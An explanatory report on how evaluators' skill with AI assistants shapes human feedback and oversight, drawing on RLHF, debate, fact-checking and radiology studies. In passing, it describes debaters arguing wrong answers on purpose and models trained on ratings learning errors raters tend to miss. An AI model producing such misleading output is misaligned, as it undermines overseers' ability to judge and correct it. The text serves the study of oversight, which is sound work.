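# How differences in evaluators' skill with AI tools affect human feedback and oversight of AI

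## What evaluators do with AI help, and what counts as skill

Companies that build large language models rely on people, called evaluators, to judge what the models produce. Some of these judgements are used in training and shape how the next version behaves. Others serve as checks, as when an evaluator tries to provoke a fault before the public does or decides which of two conflicting AI arguments to believe. Many evaluators now have an assistant, a separate AI system that looks up evidence, flags likely errors or suggests an answer, and some benefit from it more than others. Skill with AI means the ability to gain from an assistant when it is right and to resist it when it is wrong. This skill matters more as the work gets harder, because a person who cannot check an output alone has to decide how far to trust the assistant. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal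 and colleagues attribute the difficulty of supervising modern AI systems to their pace, scale and opacity.

### The three jobs

A rater sees a question and two answers and records which answer is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such choices. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", and another answers Cyril Ramaphosa but warns that its information may be out of date. The rater prefers the Ramaphosa answer. Large collections of these records are called preference data. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that the raters are mostly paid annotators, often crowdworkers or contractors.

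Developers then fit a reward model to the data. This is a model that gives any answer y to a question x a score s(x, y), and the usual formula ties scores to choices like this:

P(rater prefers y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(x, y₁) − s(x, y₂))))

When two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. The higher-scoring answer's chance rises to 73% with a one-point gap and 88% with a two-point gap. Developers find the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The formula doesn't account for who made each choice, so a careful rater and a careless one count the same unless the developers add a term for reliability (the rationality parameter,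 β).

Red-teamers write prompts meant to make a model misbehave, and developers use the successful ones to repair it. An AI assistant can propose attacks or vary one that partly worked. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) gave contractors a similar job while training CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that writes comments on faults in computer code. They paid the contractors to plant subtle bugs in code and asked them to confirm that the model missed each bug in at least one of three tries.

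In a debate, a judge reads arguments from two models (or two human experts) for opposite answers and picks an answer. Debate is a method from scalable oversight, a field that looks for ways to let people supervise systems that know or can do more than they do, so judges in these experiments usually lack knowledge or abilities that the debaters have. McAleese and colleagues point out that most early experiments used questions about short science fiction stories that the judge had not read. The debaters are the AI help here, and one of them argues for a wrong answer by design. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, which may be wrong.

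### Why the help came in

McAleese and colleagues tested contractors from the pool that produced ChatGPT's training data. Although the contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each piece of code, CriticGPT caught far more of the planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues attributed the difference mostly to short reviews, then to gaps in the contractors' knowledge of particular software libraries. CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone, so some of them were evidently checking its comments.

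In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe an automated reviewer used because AI systems were writing code faster than people could read it thoroughly. By October 2025, it was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside OpenAI. They call over-reliance "a serious risk" because a team may come to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

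On many tasks the assistant is now more accurate than the person it helps. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave the same questions to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and to more than 420 people from the recruitment site Prolific. The questions included general knowledge, long reading passages and spotting deception. The model was right 68.9% of the time on the 952 test questions, compared with 43.5% for individual raters. Taking the majority answer of several raters raised the human figure only to 49.9%. On a set of fact-finding questions, the model scored 86.7% and people scored 58.5%.

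One reason to keep human raters is that their majority was right and the model wrong on 8.9% of items. On one of the three deception datasets, the majority also outperformed the model, by 83.3% to 81.7%. Another reason is that an AI overseer may share blind spots with the system it is checking. But Xu and colleagues' comparison measures only how well lay people do without AI help, so it doesn't show which of them would use an assistant well.

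### Unassisted skill, assisted accuracy and uplift

An evaluator's unassisted skill is their accuracy without AI help. Assisted accuracy is their accuracy with it, and uplift is assisted accuracy minus unassisted skill. An expert who goes from 90% to 91% has high assisted accuracy but almost no uplift. A novice who goes from 50% to 80% has 30 points of uplift, but may have only copied the AI's answers.

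To see the copying, split the items into those where the assistant is right and those where it is wrong:

assisted accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·r

Here p is the share of items the assistant gets right. Only a and r describe the evaluator: a is the evaluator's accuracy on the items the assistant gets right, and r is the evaluator's accuracy on the items the assistant gets wrong.

Suppose an assistant is right on 800 of 1,000 items (p = 0.8), and three raters would each score 70% without its help.

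| Rater | a | r | Assisted accuracy | Uplift (points) | Correct on the 200 items the assistant gets wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defers to the assistant | 0.97 | 0.10 | 79.6% | +9.6 | 20 |
| Checks the assistant | 0.88 | 0.60 | 82.4% | +12.4 | 120 |
| Ignores the assistant | 0.70 | 0.70 | 70.0% | 0 | 140 |

The rater who defers and the rater who checks differ by less than three points in average accuracy, so they would be hard to tell apart with a modest test. On the 200 items where the assistant is wrong, they differ sixfold. Those items are the reason to have a human evaluator, because the assistant's own answer would have been enough on the other 800. The rater who ignores the assistant does best on the 200 but worst overall, so a high r does not prove skill with AI either.

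The ranking also depends on p, how often the assistant is right, which has nothing to do with the raters. With these values of a and r, the checker scores higher than the deferrer only when the assistant is right less than about 85% of the time. At p = 0.95, the deferrer scores 92.7% and the checker 86.6%. At p = 0.5, as in a consultancy experiment where the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, the deferrer scores 53.5% and the checker 74%. A developer who selects raters by their average accuracy when working with a very good assistant will therefore select the ones who defer.

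The formula suits rating and consultancy best. A debate judge gets two conflicting pieces of advice, so there is no single "assistant's answer" to condition on. Red-teaming has no answer key for the attack, so the closest measure is how many real faults a person finds with and without help.

Real data show the same cancelling-out as the invented raters. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 safety-related items and scored the majority answer of three raters per item. In one condition, the raters saw three candidate answers from the model Claude Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason. Overall accuracy was almost the same with this help (61.7%) as without it (62.5%). Accuracy rose by 7.3 points on the items Sonnet got right, but fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the items it got wrong. Because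 Sonnet was right on 65.3% of items, the gain added about 4.8 points to overall accuracy and the loss subtracted about 5.6.

These figures only approximate a and r. Shi and colleagues sorted the items by Sonnet's standalone answers, which could differ from the candidates a rater saw. Different people worked in the two conditions, and there is no record of random assignment. The scores are for whole committees, so they cannot show whether everyone deferred a little or a few people deferred completely.

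### Over-reliance, under-reliance and calibration

Evaluators over-rely on an assistant when they follow it into an error they would not have made alone, and under-rely when they stay wrong although the assistant was right. Both definitions depend on what the person would have done without help, so many experiments ask for an answer before showing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the possible outcomes. An evaluator who starts out right and gets wrong advice either keeps that answer or over-relies, while one who starts out wrong and gets right advice either switches or under-relies. Trials where the first answer and the advice agree give no information about reliance.

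When raters give no first answer, researchers compare assisted and unassisted groups. For instance, in *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) count over-reliance in their fact-checking experiments as a drop below unassisted accuracy on the items the assistant got wrong. The right baseline for r is therefore unassisted accuracy on those same items. They tend to be hard for people too, so a low r can reflect difficult questions as well as gullible raters. Shi and colleagues' unassisted committees scored 62.5% overall but only 36.7% on items Sonnet got wrong.

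How often people agree with the assistant is a common but much weaker measure. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists several versions, including how often people accept advice and how often they switch to it. None of these measures depends on whether the advice was good. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the extreme case, in which an AI is right 66.7% of the time and people follow it on exactly 66.7% of items. They score 100% if they reject it only when it is wrong, but 33.3% if they reject it only when it is right.

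Accuracy can rise just because people agree with the AI more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right on 75% of trials in all four conditions. Between the first condition and the last, the share of trials on which people followed correct advice rose from 50.8% to 58.0%, and the share on which they corrected wrong advice fell from 10.9% to 8.9%. Total accuracy, the sum of these two shares, rose from 61.7% to 66.9%. In the formula, a rose from about 0.68 to 0.77 and r fell from about 0.44 to 0.36. Participants agreed with the AI more often, but there was little sign that they had got better at telling good advice from bad.

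Calibration is the match between how far an evaluator trusts the assistant and how reliable it is. Good calibration helps, but it isn't enough to count as skill. Suppose a rater knows only that the assistant is right 80% of the time. The sensible policy is to follow it every time, which scores 80% but catches no errors, even though the rater's trust is perfectly calibrated on average. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) therefore uses a stricter standard, under which people must tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

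The assistant's stated confidence can sometimes help evaluators decide which answers to check. Researchers measure its usefulness as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is useless and 1 is perfect. Shi and colleagues got 0.73 for Sonnet. On the deception datasets, Xu and colleagues got about 0.50 for GPT-5-mini with every method they tried, so evaluators would have to find those errors another way.

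Measuring all this for one person takes many items. A rater who does 30 items with an assistant that is right 80% of the time sees about six of its errors, and an estimate of r from six errors has a standard error of around 20 percentage points. Reducing that to five points takes nearly a hundred assistant errors, which means almost 500 items with this assistant, or about 1,900 with one that is right 95% of the time. This is probably a large part of why most published figures for r describe groups.

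### Skill and values

The discussion so far assumes that each question has a right answer. Much rating work does involve such questions, such as whether a proof holds, whether a program runs, or who is president. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which reports on a large effort to curate preference data with people and AI together, found language models more reliable than human annotators on mathematics and coding questions. It also reports that ambiguous or subjective pairs of responses came up regularly, and that even trained annotators could not say with confidence which response was better. Two raters may disagree over a joke about religion because one of them missed the reference, or because they both understand it but differ over what is acceptable.

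How to handle a disagreement between annotators depends on the role they are playing. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Under "extension", annotators stand in for the designers, and an answer is wrong if the designers would have answered otherwise. Under "evidence", they report on a fact, either about the world or about what a community believes. Under "authority", they help decide how the system should behave because they represent the people it affects. Selecting annotators for accuracy makes sense when they are giving evidence about the world. It makes much less sense when they have authority, because a sample is no longer representative once the people who disagree are removed. Coyne likewise argues that high agreement between annotators is a good sign on factual questions but a poor test of quality when the purpose is to record a range of views.

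*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) argues that people often give ratings without holding a settled opinion. Some disagreement between evaluators therefore comes from neither skill nor values. The paper found that for 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent annotators from RLHF data reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful. Asking the same person equivalent questions can reveal inconsistency. But not every discarded rating is noise, because a person may answer inconsistently when torn over a hard case.

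The formula for assisted accuracy is meaningless for pure questions of values, because nothing determines when the assistant is "right". Researchers can still supply an answer key. One of Shi and colleagues' datasets consists of 800 pairs of responses scored against the preferences of the people in the original conversations. "Accuracy" there means agreeing with another person's taste without seeing some of the earlier conversation that person had seen. Deference still affects feedback on questions of values. If a rater adopts the assistant's judgment of what is offensive, the assistant's standard enters the preference data labeled as a human's, and no answer key will reveal this.

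## Tests of the same people with and without AI

To measure one person's uplift, researchers have to test that person twice, once with an AI assistant and once without. Two studies did this with enough people to compare individuals. Participants solved exam problems in one and read X-rays in the other, so neither study directly measured how well people judge AI outputs. The results also seem to conflict on who gains most. In the exam study, the weaker problem-solvers gained most from AI, while in the X-ray study, people's skill without AI barely predicted how much they would gain. Part of this conflict may come from a statistical problem that affects any test of this kind.

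### Ability alone and ability with AI

Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed the answers of 667 people who solved reasoning problems alone and with a chatbot. The chatbot used either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from Meta. Accuracy rose by 29 percentage points with GPT-4o and by 23 with Llama.

The data appear to come from *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), which recruited workers on Prolific, since the two models and the subject areas match. Each worker answered twelve multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics or moral reasoning, the first three alone and the other nine with the chatbot. About half also had to give their own answer to each of the nine before opening the chat. Everyone earned five dollars plus ten cents per correct answer.

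Twelve questions per person is very few, and different people got different ones. Someone who drew hard questions alone and easy ones with the chatbot would seem to have gained a lot. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, deals with this by estimating the difficulty of every question and the ability of every person together. In its simplest form:

P(person i answers question j correctly alone) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − bⱼ)))

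Here θ is the person's ability alone and b is the question's difficulty. Developers use the same curve for reward models, with the gap between two scores in place of ability minus difficulty. For questions answered with a chatbot, Riedl and Weidmann estimate a second ability, κ, for each person, as well as the ability of each chatbot. Suppose two people both have θ = 0, so each gets half of the questions of average difficulty (b = 0) right alone. Leaving aside the chatbot's own ability, the person with κ = 1 will get about 73% of these questions right with help, and the person with κ = 2 will get about 88% right.

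κ might have turned out to be nothing more than θ under another name. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, give the test from a later version of the analysis. It uses a score for how well a statistical model predicts new answers, and the evidence for treating θ and κ as separate abilities is a difference of 50.9 in that score, with a standard error of 10.2. A difference of five standard errors is very unlikely to be luck. The two abilities are still related, because the people who were best alone also did best with AI.

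The test does not show how much κ varies between people, that is, how much better a good user of AI is than a poor one. Each person answered only nine questions with AI, so each assisted score has a standard error of about 15 points, which makes the spread hard to estimate.

There is better evidence that the differences between people are consistent. Riedl and Rosas split the questions into those the AI could solve alone and those it could not. People who gained more on one kind tended to gain more on the other, with a correlation of 0.80 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.96). A person who only copied the chatbot would gain on the first kind but not on the second. On the second kind, people improved by 0.80 on the ability scale, which would take someone from 30% to about 49% under the formula above.

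Shi and colleagues saw the opposite, with committees of raters getting much worse with AI help on the items the model got wrong. This may be because their raters read finished answers, while the people here could converse with the chatbot. A chatbot that fails a question may still supply the right formula. Chang and colleagues also found that users sometimes recognised mistakes in the chatbot's reasoning, and that Llama made more of these mistakes. The payment for correct answers may also have helped.

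κ is not quite the same as skill with AI. It is closer to assisted accuracy with the difficulty of the questions taken out. A person can have a high κ mainly because of a high θ.

#### Theory of mind

Riedl and Weidmann suggest that differences in κ not explained by θ may come from theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows and thinks. People with more of it did better with AI but no better alone. Moment-to-moment changes in perspective-taking also affected the quality of the chatbot's replies.

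ChatBench suggests a plausible mechanism. When researchers test a language model, they give it the whole question and all of the answer options, but users often gave it something vaguer. Someone who remembers that the chatbot can't see the screen is more likely to paste in the missing part.

The researchers could not randomly assign theory of mind, so another trait could explain the link. Effort and general intelligence are the obvious candidates, but both should also help people working alone, and theory of mind showed no link with θ. This is only weak evidence against them, because a few questions per person measure θ poorly and could easily hide a modest relationship. Riedl and Rosas also say that people with no theory of mind would get no benefit from AI. They estimate that benefit at −0.07, but the interval runs from −0.84 to 0.70, so a large benefit remains possible.

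Caplin, Li and colleagues propose a different trait, an accurate idea of one's own ability. They found that workers who have it make better use of AI help. This fits the definition of skill with AI fairly well, since people who know when their own answer is unreliable have some basis for deciding when to take advice.

### Uplift among radiologists

In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) collected far more judgements from each person. Their 140 radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 cases. For each X-ray, they estimated the probability, from 0 to 100, of each of 15 findings, such as a rib fracture or an enlarged heart. For some readings, they also saw the probabilities from CheXpert, an image-reading model that performs about as well as board-certified radiologists.

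One group of 107 radiologists read 60 cases each, 30 with AI and 30 without. The other 33 radiologists read all 60 of their cases both ways, with two weeks between sessions so that they would forget the earlier reading. The reference answer was the average of the probabilities given by five experienced chest specialists. A radiologist's error is the distance from that average, and uplift here means the drop in error when the radiologist could see the AI's numbers.

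Radiologists' uplift from AI ranged from a gain of 1.44 points to a loss of 1.30. These changes are small because most findings are absent from most X-rays, and radiologists rarely make mistakes about absent findings. Their average errors without AI were only about 6 to 14 points. When radiologists judged whether an X-ray was abnormal overall, individual uplift ranged from a gain of 5.6 points to a loss of 8.9.

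To keep noise from inflating this range, Yu and colleagues had already moved each radiologist's estimate towards the group average, moving noisier estimates further. If sampling noise and real differences between radiologists have equal variance, for example, the estimate moves halfway. After this correction, the half of the radiologists with the higher uplift gained 0.47 points on average and the other half lost 0.36. The average effect of the AI was therefore close to zero, but a large share of the radiologists did worse with it than without it.

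Dividing people by their results always produces a gap between the halves. Yu and colleagues used the gap between their two groups of radiologists as a benchmark for a perfect predictor, then tested three real predictors: years of experience, a specialty in chest radiology, and experience with AI tools. None predicted how much a radiologist gained from AI. They also combined all three in a model, fitted it on half of the radiologists and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. The radiologists predicted to gain less gained 0.09 points, and those predicted to gain more gained 0.07.

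The result for AI experience matters most here because experience is the study's closest proxy for skill with AI. It is a crude proxy, since radiologists reported in a survey only whether they had used AI tools, not how well they used them.

The effect of AI assistance depended on the AI's accuracy. When the AI's probability was within 20 points of the reference answer, radiologists' error fell by 0.68 points. When it was more than 80 points off, their error rose by 16.8 points. Such large mistakes were rare, with 371 observations against 176,130 in the accurate group, but radiologists clearly followed some of them. These figures are averages across all radiologists, so they do not show which ones resisted the AI's mistakes.

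### Regression to the mean

Most of the apparently strong link between radiologists' skill without AI and how much they gained from using it was an artefact. Those who made larger errors without AI seemed to gain more from it, and the most accurate seemed to get worse.

Suppose that 300 raters would each get 70% of items right in the long run, with or without an AI assistant. Each rater judges 20 items alone (set A) and 20 with the assistant. Luck will spread the scores by about ten points either side of 70%. The 100 raters with the lowest scores on set A will average about 59%, although they are as skilled as the rest. Their bad luck does not repeat, so with the assistant they average 70% and appear to have gained 11 points. The top 100 fall from 81% to 70%, so the assistant appears to have made them worse by 11 points.

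The pattern disappears if every rater judges another 20 items alone (set B) and we use set A to identify the weak raters and set B as the baseline for measuring uplift.

| Raters grouped by set A | Alone, set A | Alone, set B | With assistant | Uplift from set A | Uplift from set B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest 100 | 59% | 70% | 70% | +11 | 0 |
| Middle 100 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0 |
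| Highest 100 | 81% | 70% | 70% | −11 | 0 |

Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Real raters do differ in skill, which makes the artefact smaller without removing it. Yu and colleagues work out its size. Someone who plots uplift against measured error will find a line with this slope:

apparent slope = (C + N) / (S + N)

S is the variance in people's true unassisted error, N is the variance added by noise, and C is the true covariance between unassisted error and uplift. If there is no true link, C is zero and the slope of measured uplift on measured unassisted error is N / (S + N). This is above zero whenever there is noise, so weaker people will seem to gain more even though they don't.

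Yu and colleagues avoided the problem with split sampling, which works like sets A and B. They used one unassisted case as the baseline for uplift and measured the radiologist's skill only on the other unassisted cases, rotating through the cases to use all of their data. Split sampling removes N from the top of the fraction. N is also in the bottom, where it flattens the slope and could hide a real link, so they corrected for that separately.

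Without split sampling, each extra point of unassisted error was associated with 0.36 points of extra uplift, a highly significant result. With split sampling, the slope was still positive but no longer significant. The radiologists with the smallest errors had seemed to do 1.15 points worse with AI, but split sampling reduced this to a 0.25-point drop, which could be due to chance.

Weaker radiologists could still gain modestly more from AI, since a result that loses significance doesn't prove there is no link. Even with split sampling, they gained significantly more on three of the 15 findings until Yu and colleagues corrected for having run 15 tests. The researchers could show with confidence that the radiologists who were accurate without AI were mostly also the accurate ones with it.

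### Do weaker people really gain more?

Regression to the mean would produce the pattern Riedl and Weidmann found, in which weaker solvers gained most. If their data come from ChatBench, there is a severe danger that the finding reflects this effect. A person with an even chance on every question will get one or none right out of three half of the time, so sorting people by such a score is close to sorting them by luck.

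Item response theory gives some protection against this bias. It treats each score as a noisy measure of ability, and a Bayesian version like Riedl and Weidmann's pulls extreme estimates towards the average. If the model directly estimates how ability alone (θ) and ability with AI (κ) vary together, and its assumptions hold, it can recover the true relationship. If a researcher instead takes each person's estimated θ and then checks whether κ − θ is larger for people with a low θ, the bias returns, because an error in θ enters both sides of the comparison with opposite signs. Their summary describes an adjustment for task difficulty and user ability, which is weaker protection than measuring ability on separate questions.

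The workers who answered first and then opened the chat gave nine more answers alone. These answers help to estimate θ, but the workers then answered the same nine questions with AI. If they had got a question right by luck the first time, their answer with AI could only stay right or become wrong.

Comparing gains in percentage points is also a problem because whether a weaker person gains more than a stronger one depends on the scale. A person who scores 80% alone can't gain more than 20 points. The same rise of 1.5 on the ability scale takes one person from 30% to 66%, a gain of 36 points, and another from 80% to 95%, a gain of 15.

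*Floor Raiser or Ceiling Limiter?* (2026), a study of children who made up stories with and without AI, reports that the third of the children with the best unassisted stories did worse with AI. It warns that this could be regression to the mean, because each child's gain is calculated from the unassisted score, and that only a separate earlier test could rule this out. However, children who rated their own writing lower also tended to gain more, and those ratings don't depend on whether one particular story happened to turn out well.

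A cleaner design sorts people by something fixed before the experiment, such as education. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment that did this. Among people without AI, 49.5% of the less educated and 64.7% of the more educated found the root cause of the problem in their task. Among those with AI, the figures were 84.1% and 88.1%. The less educated group gained 11.2 percentage points more, and regression to the mean cannot explain that. Some of the difference arises because the more educated group had less room to improve. The difference is less dramatic when measured by the odds of success, which AI multiplied by about 5.4 in the less educated group and 4.0 in the more educated one.

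People who perform worse without AI probably gain more from it on some tasks, but that doesn't necessarily mean they use it well. If an assistant is right 85% of the time, a person who starts at 50% and copies every answer gains 35 percentage points, while one who starts at 80% gains five. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), the assistant was right 85% of the time, more often than any worker, and every worker improved after seeing its advice.

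This could also explain why the two main studies had different results. GPT-4o was far better at mathematics than most of the Prolific workers, so even simply copying its answers would have helped the weakest workers most. CheXpert was only about as good as the radiologists, so copying it would have helped them little.

### Averages over hundreds of experiments

Reviews of the wider literature support the idea that the gap between person and AI matters a great deal. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores, with a small correction for sample size. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64, but fell short of the better of the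 person or the AI alone by 0.23.

The shortfall came from experiments where the AI was stronger than the people. In those, the combination scored 0.54 below the AI alone. Where people were stronger, the combination scored 0.46 above the people alone. In an example from Vaccaro and colleagues, one research team used the same set-up for two tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on both. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, so they would have done better to follow it every time. People telling birds apart were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. The proposed explanation is that people who know a task well also know when to trust their own answer.

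If that is right, unassisted skill and skill with AI are more closely related than the radiologists' results might suggest. But the comparison is between tasks, and a pattern across tasks may not hold across people doing the same task.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since automated their review. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), AI agents search for studies, read them, extract the numbers, and repeat the process as new work appears. The run of October 26, 2026 covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If people alone averaged 60% with a standard deviation of 20 points, that would raise their average to about 71%. In the 171 results that also tested AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better, people alone or AI alone.

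The overall findings have therefore changed little, even though AI has become much better. The 0.53 figure may be somewhat high. Smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

Crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did (p < 0.001), whereas the 2024 review had found no significant difference by type of participant. Many of the raters who give feedback on AI models are crowdworkers. If the result holds for them, experiments with doctors or students will overstate how much an AI assistant helps these raters.

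It is far from settled that crowdworkers gain less from AI than doctors do. Researchers give the two groups different tasks, and Vaccaro and colleagues, who treat the comparison as exploratory, tested each characteristic separately without correcting for the number of tests. Crowdworkers also don't always gain little. Chang and colleagues recruited on Prolific, and workers like theirs are probably the ones who gained 23 to 29 points in Riedl and Weidmann's analysis.

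Both reviews found very large variation between the results of different experiments. Each result averages over an experiment's participants, so neither review can show how much individuals differ.

### From puzzles and X-rays to judging AI outputs

A rater who checks a factual claim with an assistant's suggestion is in much the same position as a radiologist looking at CheXpert's numbers. In both cases there is a right answer, the advice may be wrong, and the person makes the final decision. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Assisted raters can reasonably be expected to follow some of the assistant's serious errors too, and accurate raters to stay mostly accurate. In Yu and colleagues' study, years of experience and familiarity with AI did not predict how people responded to the AI, so they may be poor criteria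 for choosing overseers. Yu and colleagues recommend measuring each person's response directly.

Regression to the mean is a statistical effect, so it applies fully to tests of raters too. If a developer tests raters with and without an assistant, and uses the same items to identify the weak raters and to measure their gains, the weak raters will appear to benefit most even if the assistant is useless.

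Riedl and Weidmann's result on theory of mind applies less easily to rating finished AI output. Their participants steered the chatbot, and part of κ is the ability to ask it good questions. A rater who receives a finished critique or three candidate answers doesn't question the chatbot. Theory of mind might still help such a rater guess where the assistant is likely to go wrong, but the study didn't test that.

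Red-teamers steer their AI assistant and write something instead of choosing from a list. In the 2024 review, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone on tasks where people chose between options (−0.27), but slightly better on tasks where they created something (+0.19). The second figure was not significantly different from zero, but the difference between the two figures was significant. Only about 10% of the results came from creation tasks, so most of this literature has little bearing on red-teaming.

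None of the assistants in the two main studies was trying to mislead anyone. CheXpert's errors were accidental, and some were large enough that a radiologist might have noticed them. A debater arguing for the wrong answer will try to make it look right, and a model trained on human ratings may learn to produce errors that raters tend to miss. People who aren't misled by accidental errors may still be misled by these arguments and errors. In AI oversight, the assistant may also share blind spots with the model being evaluated, a risk that doesn't arise when radiologists read X-rays.

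Most raters also never learn whether they were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examines the experiments from the 2024 review to see whether such feedback matters. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better when participants found out the correct answers afterwards, although that evidence is tentative. When participants got this feedback, explanations from the AI were associated with better results than either the human or the AI achieved alone. Without it, explanations were associated with worse results, and this is the situation of raters who see an assistant's reasons but never the correct answers.

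Finally, how well people use AI depends partly on whether others can see how much they rely on it. *Barriers to AI Adoption* compared workers whose reliance on AI was private with workers whose reliance was visible. It counted workers as successful collaborators if they beat the AI's own score of 85%. Making reliance visible reduced the number of successful collaborators by a quarter. The same effect could occur at companies that record how often raters accept an assistant's suggestions, and those companies would then be measuring raters' worry about appearances along with their skill.

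## Experiments with raters who are given an AI assistant

Exam problems and X-rays only resemble the work of an AI evaluator. In other experiments, people did tasks much closer to that work. They checked a chatbot's sentences, questioned a model about its answers, or scored teaching videos while seeing an AI reviewer's comments. Most of these experiments put each person in a single condition and report averages for whole groups, so they are better evidence of which kinds of help mislead raters than of which raters are misled.

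### OpenAI's critics

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to comment on the faults in answers to questions. Two years later, McAleese and colleagues built CriticGPT for the same purpose, but trained it with RLHF and mostly on computer code. Contractors who reviewed code with its help started from a review CriticGPT had drafted. They often kept its comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often added their own. Their reviews were more thorough than those of contractors working alone. However, the assisted contractors caught only about as many bugs as CriticGPT did by itself, and contributed mainly by removing false alarms.

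Deleting the assistant's false comments and keeping the true ones is a good example of skill with AI. Counting how often each contractor did this would measure the skill directly, but the published breakdown covers the contractors only as a group. McAleese and colleagues think it is "surely possible to find some people" who would outperform the models, but they did not look for them.

### Sending uncertain items to people

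Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave raters 1,918 sentences to fact-check, taken from answers that Google's chatbot, Gemini, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority verdict served as the answer key. The raters were Prolific workers whom the researchers had screened for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. Bridgers described this design in *Scalable Oversight* (2024), a talk about the project, as a kind of sandwich in which the raters are weaker than the AI and the AI is weaker than the experts. It lets researchers test whether people can supervise a system that outperforms them while experts still know the right answers.

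The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on human demonstrations. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times on every sentence, threw out badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. They defined the AI's confidence as the share of the remaining runs that agreed with that verdict.

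The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, while the 475 raters averaged 75.1% without help. But as the AI's confidence fell, its accuracy dropped steeply, and the raters' accuracy dropped less. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, and the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore used the raters' votes on these 280 sentences and the AI's verdicts on the other 1,638. This added a net total of about 30 correct verdicts and raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

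The 62% threshold was chosen on the same sentences used to measure the gain, so the reported gain is probably slightly too high. The method also needs a confidence score that tracks accuracy, so it would have failed on Xu and colleagues' deception questions, where the model's confidence was uninformative.

### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues next tried to help raters on the uncertain sentences, even though the assistant was worse at these than the raters were. They split a pool of raters into ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked alone, and each of the others saw a different selection of the AI's work, which could include its search results, selected evidence (word-for-word quotations with links), reasoning, verdict and confidence. One of these groups saw two opposing write-ups, much like a short debate.

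Of the nine forms of assistance, only the search results and evidence, shown without reasoning or a verdict, significantly raised overall accuracy. The table compares this form with the fullest write-up that left out the confidence score.

| What raters saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
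| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Jain and colleagues do not state the 45% in their text, but it follows from the other figures in the row and the AI's 60.5% accuracy. Raters who saw everything did best where the AI was right but far worse than unassisted raters where it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out in the average.

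This is probably because a quotation stays useful even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. If the AI finds the right web page but misreads it, a rater who sees only the passage can still read it correctly, while one who also sees the AI's reasoning and verdict may adopt the misreading. Jain and colleagues sorted the sentences by whether the AI's verdict was right, so some of the "wrong" cases probably came with good evidence. Raters with evidence also spent longer on each sentence than raters working alone, perhaps because they were opening the linked pages.

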